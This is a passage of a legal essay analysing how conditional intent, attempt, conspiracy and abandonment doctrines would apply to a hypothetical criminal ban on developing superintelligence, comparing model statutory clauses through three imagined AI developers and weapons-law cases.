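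Two academics suggested to the Law Commission that it should be enough for conspirators to intend to go ahead *even if* the incriminating fact turned out to be true. C might have such an intention if its board had resolved to finish the next model whatever it became. The commission preferred a standard of recklessness, which would be even easier to prove against C. But recklessness would have been enough only for surrounding facts, such as where money came from. The proposal still required intention about the results of the defendants' own conduct. A superintelligence looks more like a result than a surrounding fact, so C might escape liability even under the proposed rule.

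The same distinction between foresight and intention applies to people who help. In R v Jogee (2016), two men went to a house and started a violent confrontation, and one of them killed a man with a kitchen knife. The UK Supreme Court held that foreseeing that his companion might do serious harm was not enough to make the other man guilty of murder. He had to intend to assist or encourage the crime. The court added that this intention can be conditional, as when armed bank robbers hope that nobody will resist but all intend to shoot if somebody does. A cloud company that rents computers to Developer A would therefore not become an accomplice just by foreseeing that A might succeed. An investor who funds A so that it can build superintelligence if the tests go well is much more exposed to liability.

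### Safety research as a step towards the offence

Developer A pays researchers to make superintelligence safe. If they succeed, A's condition is met and it will build superintelligence. A prosecutor could therefore call their work a step towards the offence, and progress on safety would bring A closer to breaking the law.

The argument has parallels in drug cases. A smuggler might hire a doctor to make sure that couriers can swallow packets of cocaine without dying. The doctor makes the smuggling less dangerous and also helps it go ahead. In *Dworken*, the First Circuit counted the buyers' efforts to get their own conditions met as evidence against them, noting that Gay had worked hard to persuade Cunniff that his terms were reasonable. In the same court's *United States v. Doyon* (1999), prosecutors argued that the defendant had attempted to possess drugs by paying off an old debt to his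 supplier, because that would help him get another delivery. The court thought the question was close but upheld the conviction. Paying a debt is not part of possessing drugs, but it can remove an obstacle to getting them, just as solving a safety problem removes an obstacle to building superintelligence.

The main counterargument is that safety research does little to corroborate a criminal purpose. A substantial step must corroborate that purpose strongly, but university scientists and government institutes do the same research with no plan to build anything. Someone who hopes to show that superintelligence can never be safe might do it too. Doyon's debt was stronger evidence because it was a drug debt. Developer A's published aim provides some of the corroboration needed, but the research itself adds hardly any.

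Treating safety research as a step towards the offence could also discourage such research, because a company that trained powerful systems without doing any would have a cleaner record than Developer A. A prosecutor could answer that the careless company would gain very little, since it would still face charges over its training runs. That is a good answer for companies that do both kinds of work, and it means that prosecutors would seldom need to rely on the safety research. But it doesn't help a small institute that does only safety research and hopes somebody will one day build superintelligence safely. Its staff would risk prosecution for work that the legislature presumably wants done, unless the ban exempted them.

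However, the label "safety" doesn't settle the matter, because safety research can also make AI more useful or capable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer, partly to make AI follow human wishes. It also made chatbots far more useful and helped turn them into a mass-market product. A company that builds automated researchers to work on safety may find them equally good at making models more capable. The British draft covers work on automating AI research, apparently with no exception for work done for safety reasons.

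On balance, general safety research should not count as a substantial step, even when a company with Developer A's plan carries it out. Testing a particular candidate to decide whether to finish it is more like Root's visit to the marijuana store, because a company has little reason to run such a test unless it is considering completing the system. Even then, the test would be better treated as evidence of what A intended by the training run than as a separate crime.

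If a ban lasts until superintelligence is safe, most of the prosecutor's argument no longer applies. Safety research is then the way to end the ban, and developers who plan to finish building superintelligence only after the ban ends are planning to act lawfully.

### Whether stopping after a failed test undoes the attempt

Developer A might claim that it abandoned the attempt if it has taken a substantial step and then stops because its system fails a safety test. Under the Code, a defendant has a defence if they gave up their criminal purpose completely and voluntarily. They need to produce some evidence of this, and the prosecution then has to disprove it.

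Giving up a crime isn't voluntary if the reason is a newly discovered circumstance that makes the crime harder to accomplish or getting caught more likely. Whether a failed test makes the crime harder depends on what A wanted. If its goal was a safe superintelligence, the failure is an obstacle, and A has stopped for much the same reason as a burglar who can't open the safe. If A could have finished a dangerous superintelligence, only its own decision stopped it. So calling safety a condition rather than part of the goal helps A here too.

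It is harder to show that a developer's renunciation would be complete. Under the Code, someone who postpones a crime until a better time, or switches to a similar target, has not completely renounced it. A developer that shelves a failed model until safety research catches up is postponing, and one that starts on a new design is switching to a similar target. Only a company that closed the whole programme would clearly meet this standard, and Developer A's plan does not require that.

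Dworken weakens A's position. Rogove claimed that he had abandoned the deal, but the First Circuit found that he was only dissatisfied with the terms offered and had not had a "change of heart". Developer A always planned to stop if a test went badly, so a court that took the same approach would probably conclude that its purpose had not changed when it stopped.

Courts disagree, though, about whether a buyer who walks away from a drug deal has attempted to possess the drugs. In United States v. Joyce (1982), a man flew to St. Louis with $22,000 in cash to buy cocaine, but left when an undercover agent refused to open the package. The Eighth Circuit held that he had not attempted to possess it, because he gave up before handing over the money. In United States v. McDowell (1983), the Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who withdrew when an agent wouldn't let him sample the cocaine.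 The First Circuit thought Joyce was wrong. A court that followed Joyce might acquit Developer A because the developer had stopped before an essential step, with no need for a defence of abandonment.

That could be important, because the defence may not be available. The First Circuit only assumed that it existed, the Sixth Circuit rejected it in United States v. Shelton (1994), and English law does not recognise it for attempts. There is a good practical reason to allow it here. According to its sponsors, the American bill would punish attempts as severely as completed violations. Without the defence, a company whose work already amounted to an attempt would have no legal incentive to stop after a failed test, and a legislature worried about unsafe superintelligence should want it to have that incentive.

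### The three developers from theory to the final step

The table uses the Code's test for attempt. It assumes that creating superintelligence is permanently banned and that Developer B is waiting for the ban to be repealed.

| Stage | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | No attempt, but possibly a conspiracy | No offence | No offence |
| Safety research | Probably no attempt, though it may be evidence of the plan | No offence | No offence |
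| Buying computing power | An attempt only if other evidence clearly links the purchase to superintelligence | Probably no offence | No attempt |
| Large training run | Probably an attempt if the run is meant to lead to superintelligence | No offence after repeal; before it, B is in A's position | No attempt without a decision to build |
| Final step | An attempt, or the full offence if it succeeds | Lawful after repeal | An attempt or the full offence if C has decided to take it |

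**Computing power.** The First Circuit cited a case in which ordering and receiving the chemicals for making amphetamines counted as an attempt, even though the man had not started making any. The chips that Developer A buys have far more lawful uses than those chemicals, and the Code's examples of substantial steps cover materials mainly when they are specially designed for the crime or serve no lawful purpose for the defendant. A purchase order that described the chips as intended for the final superintelligence run would strengthen the case for treating the purchase as an attempt.

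The training run is the earliest stage at which a charge of attempt against Developer A looks strong. The run is expensive, the company's records will show what it was for, and it produces part of what A is trying to build. An English court might still regard a run that produces only an intermediate model as preparation, as the court in Geddes regarded the rucksack. It would find it harder to regard the run meant to produce the superintelligence itself that way.

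If Developer B is waiting for leading scientists to declare superintelligence safe, and not for repeal, then under a permanent ban it is planning to break the law. O'Hadhmaill would then be a worrying precedent, because B's managers might be guilty of conspiracy while they waited, particularly if they were stockpiling chips for the day of the announcement. If the ban instead lifted on the same conditions B is waiting for, the stockpile would be preparation for something lawful.

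Developer C can get far into its research without committing an attempt, although a ban that covers recklessness or precursor skills could apply to it much earlier. Once C learns that the next run will almost certainly produce a superintelligence, it can no longer say that it was undecided if it starts the run. The Code requires purpose about a defendant's own conduct, but the defendant need not want the forbidden result if they believe it will follow.

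## Wording a ban so that it settles the question

A legislature could settle most arguments about safety conditions in advance by writing the answer into the ban. The five model clauses below are illustrative, and none comes from a real bill. They all start from the same basic offence:

> A person commits an offence by training an AI system, or acquiring computing power to train one, with intent to develop superintelligence.

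This offence covers training models and buying chips, so prosecutors would not need the law of attempt. To compare the clauses, suppose the ban is permanent and each developer has already trained a model or bought chips. Developer A has finished a large training run and will turn the model into a superintelligence if its tests go well. Developer B has filled a warehouse with chips to use if Congress ever repeals the ban. Developer C has trained a model as big as A's to improve its coding assistant, and hasn't decided whether to go further.

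### Leaving conditions to the courts

The simplest option is to enact the basic offence and add nothing about conditions. Congress did this with carjacking, and the courts took five years to settle what the words meant.

Under this clause, A would probably be guilty. A court is likely to follow Holloway in treating conditional intent as intent, and a permanent ban covers even a safe superintelligence. B would probably be acquitted. It intends to develop superintelligence one day, but a court would hesitate to punish a plan to do something only once it is legal. C would be acquitted because it has made no decision.

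If a ban's wording only probably settles the question, the companies would be making their largest investments while they waited for a test case, and the first defendants might be engineers facing long prison sentences.

### Making every condition irrelevant

A stricter legislature could add a sentence:

> It does not matter that the intent is conditional, whatever the condition is.

Three American states have similar general rules, but with an exception. In the Delaware Code's *General Provisions Concerning Offenses*, the fact that an intention was conditional is "immaterial". *Conditional intent* in the Hawaii Revised Statutes provides that where an offence requires a particular intent, "it is immaterial that such intent was conditional". Under *General requirements of culpability* in the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes, the element of intent "is established although such intent is conditional".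 All three contain the Model Penal Code's exception for a condition that "negatives the harm or evil" the law was meant to prevent. The model clause is harsher because it has no exception.

Under these rules, a state legislature also can't always leave conditions to the courts. If Pennsylvania enacted only the basic offence, its general rule and the exception would presumably apply automatically.

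The official commentary in the Hawaii Revised Statutes says that the exception will not apply often. Its example is a burglar who intends to steal only if nobody else is in the building. The condition makes the burglary safer for the occupants, but they still lose their property, so the burglar has no excuse. A is in much the same position under a permanent ban.

A would therefore be guilty under the strict clause, with little room for dispute. Read literally, the clause would make B guilty too, since waiting for repeal is also a condition. That result is hard to defend, because B has resolved to obey the law for as long as it is in force.

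C should be acquitted, but it would be at some risk of conviction. A prosecutor could say that C intends to build superintelligence *if its board votes to*, and that the clause makes the "if" irrelevant. On Ferrero's account this is a mistake, because a company that still has to decide has no conditional intention. Jurors who have just heard that conditions don't matter could easily miss this distinction. The main drawback of the clause is that it may catch companies that haven't decided whether to build. A legislature could reduce the risk with a definition, such as "a person has a conditional intent only if they have already decided what to do when the condition is met".

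### Naming the harm

The legislature could instead adopt the Model Penal Code's exception and specify the harm:

> Intent counts even if it is conditional, unless meeting the condition would prevent the loss of human control over AI, which is the harm this Act is meant to prevent.

The state codes leave courts to work out what harm each offence was meant to prevent. For a ban on superintelligence, that could take a long trial, because the ban's supporters have many different fears. Naming the harm in the ban settles the question, and the wording largely decides A's case. Under the wording above, A has a good defence, since it will finish only a system that it can control. If the legislature added "or the development of superintelligence without public consent", A would lose that defence.

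The clause's drawback is that it lets a private safety claim excuse a crime. A jury that believed A's managers would have to acquit them, even if their tests regularly passed unsafe systems, unless the judge held that a fallible test doesn't prevent the harm. A drafter could require an independent body to certify the condition, but the excuse would then depend on official approval instead of A's judgement.

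On a strict reading, B, the company waiting for the law to change, has a weaker defence than the one already training, because B's condition does not prevent the loss of human control. Repealing a ban doesn't make superintelligence controllable, and Congress might repeal it for other reasons, such as fear that China was about to build superintelligence first. A judge would probably find some way to acquit B, but a drafter shouldn't rely on that.

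### Accepting only legal permission

A fourth clause would recognise a single excuse:

> It does not matter that the intent is conditional, unless the person intends to develop superintelligence only after the repeal of this Act or with a licence granted under it.

A would be guilty and B would not. C would again be acquitted for lack of a decision. Nobody would need to define "safe", and a court could look up the statute or the licence to check whether the condition had been met.

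However, the licence would have to exist. The charters Stan describes in the American bill are for advanced AI, not superintelligence, so under that bill only repeal would count.

The clause as drafted also has a loophole. A could announce that it will complete its superintelligence only if Congress repeals the ban, then carry on with the training runs it had already planned. It would be excused as B is, even though it had a half-built system. The simplest fix is to excuse acquiring computing power but not training, since a company that is really waiting can store chips without running them.

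The clause could discourage safety work. Suppose A's researchers train experimental models to learn how to control a superintelligence, and A means to build one if they succeed. The work may benefit everyone, but each experiment is an offence because A intends to develop superintelligence and has no licence. A's lawyers would probably advise it to cancel the experiments. A licensing agency could prevent this by approving research quickly, though an agency that feared blame for an accident might approve nothing.

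### Exempting listed purposes

The last clause protects the research directly:

> This section does not apply to safety research or security testing, if the type and scale of the work are consistent with that purpose.

Weapons law has worked this way for decades. Factories and hospitals need many poisonous chemicals, so the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention permits them for "purposes not prohibited", which include industry, agriculture, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. Under the U.S. Code, which follows the treaty, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and its "type and quantity" fit that purpose. The treaty also limits each country to a total of one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals.

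*Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* in the U.S. Code (2013) sets out two levels of offence for germs and toxins. Knowingly developing or possessing an agent "for use as a weapon" carries up to life imprisonment. Knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that isn't "reasonably justified" by a protective, research or other peaceful purpose carries up to ten years, and prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone planned a weapon.

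The lesser offence would be a useful model for AI. A's safety researchers want both to make AI safe and to see A build superintelligence, and a jury would find it almost impossible to say which purpose mattered more. A jury could more easily decide whether safety research could reasonably justify the size of a particular training run. A's small experiments would pass this test whatever its managers hoped for, but the large run would probably fail, so A would be guilty only for that run. B's chips are not safety research, so its case would be as uncertain as under the basic offence. C wouldn't need the exemption, because it doesn't intend to develop superintelligence.

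### Plans to use a poison only under some condition

Weapons law also gives some indication of how courts treat someone who keeps a forbidden thing for a situation that may never arise. Around 2000, Jeff Levenderis, an Ohio man, made ricin in his kitchen from castor beans. He kept it in a coffee can in his freezer until 2011, when the FBI removed 35.9 grams, enough to kill more than 250 people. According to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Levenderis* (2015), he had thought of killing himself in a house fire, with bottles of ricin hanging in the doorways and signs to keep the firefighters out. He had also considered threatening a cousin with it and poisoning his stepfather's soup. He had carried out none of these plans in ten years. A jury convicted him of possessing a toxin for use as a weapon, and the appeals court upheld the conviction.

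Levenderis didn't dispute that his purpose was not peaceful, so the Sixth Circuit never ruled on conditional intent. It compared his case to that of Hessam Ghane, who had told doctors that *if* he killed himself, he would use the cyanide in his flat. Police found 177 grams of cyanide. Ghane was convicted under the chemical weapons law and sentenced to eight years and one month (U.S. Department of Justice, *Chemist sentenced for possessing cyanide*, 2011).

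These cases suggest that someone who kept ricin to use only if a burglar broke in would probably be guilty, because the condition affects only when they would use it as a weapon. They couldn't rely on the word "protective" either, at least if courts read it as the chemical treaty does, to mean defences such as masks and antidotes. A laboratory that stored the same toxin to test an antidote if there were ever an attack would be exempt. By the same reasoning, an AI exemption for "defence" should cover tools for stopping a hostile superintelligence, but not a superintelligence that a developer builds in case a rival builds one.

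The comparison with A is imperfect because Levenderis planned to use his ricin to hurt or frighten people, whereas A might plan to use a superintelligence to cure cancer. The biological weapons law allows any "peaceful" purpose. If a legislature copied that exemption into a ban on superintelligence, A would have an excellent defence, and so would nearly every other developer. Weapons laws can have such a broad exemption because they are aimed at a use, but a permanent ban on superintelligence is aimed at the technology itself, so its list of exempt purposes has to be short and closed.

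### False claims to an exemption

People do falsely claim exempt purposes, and juries sometimes disbelieve them. In 1992 Douglas Baker's wife took a coffee can to a sheriff's office in Minnesota. The can held ricin, rubber gloves and a note to "Doug" that warned him the slightest contact would kill him and ended "Good hunting!!" Baker told the FBI that he had meant to sprinkle the powder on his cabbages as an insecticide. In *United States v. Baker* (1996), the Eighth Circuit held that a jury could reasonably have found this false, but it reversed his conviction because his joint trial with another man had been unfair to him.

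Kenneth Olsen, of Washington state, said he had made ricin just to see if he could. According to the Los Angeles Times (2004), investigators suspected him of planning to kill his wife but lacked the evidence to charge attempted murder, so prosecutors charged him under the biological weapons law. A jury convicted him. Curiosity is a weak explanation for making a poison, and a jury probably wouldn't accept it as C's reason for a training run that cost a billion dollars.

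Sham claims would be harder to expose in AI. Hardly anyone uses ricin to protect crops, but safety researchers do train large models and test dangerous capabilities. A company could rename a product team "alignment" without changing its work. The test of type and scale would catch the crudest cases. To catch the rest, a regulator would need to see the company's research plans before the training run started.

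A ban that exempts only listed purposes can also cover too much. Until 2001, the U.S. Code's definition of "for use as a weapon" excluded only peaceful purposes. Congress then changed it to include possession for anything other than a listed purpose. The chemical weapons law has a similar structure. Prosecutors used it against a woman who smeared chemicals on the car door and letterbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a small burn on her thumb. In Bond v. United States (2014), the Supreme Court held that this was not a chemical weapon in the ordinary sense. If a ban on superintelligence made every large training run illegal unless its purpose was on a list, C would be committing a crime until coding assistants were added to the list.

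### The outcomes compared

| Clause | Developer A (large training run) | Developer B (chips in storage) | Developer C (undecided) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic offence only | Probably guilty | Probably not guilty | Not guilty | Years of uncertainty |
| Every condition irrelevant | Guilty | Guilty, if read literally | Not guilty, but at some risk | Catches companies that keep their options open |
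| Exception for conditions that prevent loss of control | Not guilty, if its plan is genuine and its tests are good enough | Unclear | Not guilty | Private safety claims become an excuse |
| Only repeal or a licence excuses | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Discourages safety work |
| Safety research and security testing exempt | Guilty for the large run, not for genuine safety research | Probably not guilty | Not guilty | Invites sham exemptions |

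### Fair notice and the word "safe"

American courts can strike down a criminal law as unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it leaves the police to decide. In the late 1990s, Montana's only daytime speed rule for cars on the open road was to drive at a "reasonable and prudent" speed. A patrolman ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 miles an hour, but gave no opinion about what speed would have been reasonable. In State v. Stanko (1998), the Montana Supreme Court held that the rule was too vague to punish drivers for speed alone, and the legislature soon replaced it with a numerical limit.

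"Safe" could be vaguer than "reasonable and prudent", because drivers have experience of roads, but nobody has built a superintelligence. There are no agreed examples of a safe one, and the word could cover the risks of theft and war as well as loss of control.

Still, courts tolerate considerable imprecision. Careless driving and negligent homicide are crimes, and both depend on judgements of degree. Ghane also lost his argument that the chemical weapons law was too vague, even though his guilt depended on what counts as a "peaceful purpose". But ordinary people can recognise clear cases of peaceful and unpeaceful uses of cyanide, and they can't yet do the same for superintelligence.

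It matters a lot where a ban uses the word "safe". If the offence is developing an *unsafe* superintelligence, the word defines the crime, and a court could strike down the whole ban because the word is vague. If the offence is developing any superintelligence and "safe" appears only in an exception, a company can be sure of obeying the law by developing none. A would then be unwise to complain about vagueness, because a court that agreed might strike out the exception and leave the ban, taking away A's only excuse.

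Clear drafting matters even where courts read statutes generously. The Delaware Code requires judges to follow the "fair import" of the words rather than the old rule of construing criminal laws strictly, but it also lists fair warning among its general purposes. A legislature could give that warning by writing the required tests into the ban, but any list written now would probably be out of date before anyone was ready to take them. A licence is better in this respect because the agency can decide later what "safe" requires, and the developer finds out before it acts.

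### Whether a ban should take any notice of conditions

The best argument for ignoring conditions is that they are easy to invent. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* compares AI developers to multinationals that avoid as much tax as the law allows, and warns that the world can't risk a ban that companies can avoid 80% of the time. The essay doesn't discuss conditional intent, but its point applies. If a safety condition excused a developer, every company's lawyers would draft one, and a board could adopt it in an afternoon. The essay recommends measurable limits like those in nuclear agreements, which treat eight kilograms of plutonium as significant whatever its owner intends.

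A developer's intent to finish a superintelligence only if it proves safe does not reduce the dangers of the race or of half-finished systems. A legislature persuaded by this could remove purpose from the offence and punish any training run above a limit, but it would need to do so explicitly. Under the Delaware Code, for example, an offence created outside the criminal code can omit the requirement of a guilty state of mind only where it "plainly appears" that the legislature meant to do so.

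But a law that ignored conditions while keeping intent as an element of the crime would threaten B with the same sentence as a company in the middle of its final training run. That is unfair to B, which has chosen to obey, and it is bad policy, because a company that gains nothing by waiting has less reason to wait. The sponsors of the American bill complain that developers have broken their promises to pause, so they can hardly want a law that counts such a promise as an admission of guilt even when the developer keeps it.

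It seems right to base leniency on conduct rather than state of mind, so B should get it for waiting and A should not, even if A is just as sincere about safety. An inspector can see whether B's chips are switched on, but a jury has to guess whether A would really stop after a failed test. Even if B is lying about its motives, it does little harm as long as it trains nothing. A's sincerity would be better considered at sentencing, where a judge can give it some weight without acquitting a company that has done what the ban forbids.

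A legislature that accepted this could combine several of the clauses. It would excuse companies that buy equipment to use only after repeal or under a licence, if they register the equipment and let inspectors check that it is idle. It would define conditional intent to require a decision already made, which protects C. It would exempt safety research up to a stated scale and require a licence above that. A could then continue most of its safety research but would need someone else's permission for the large training run.
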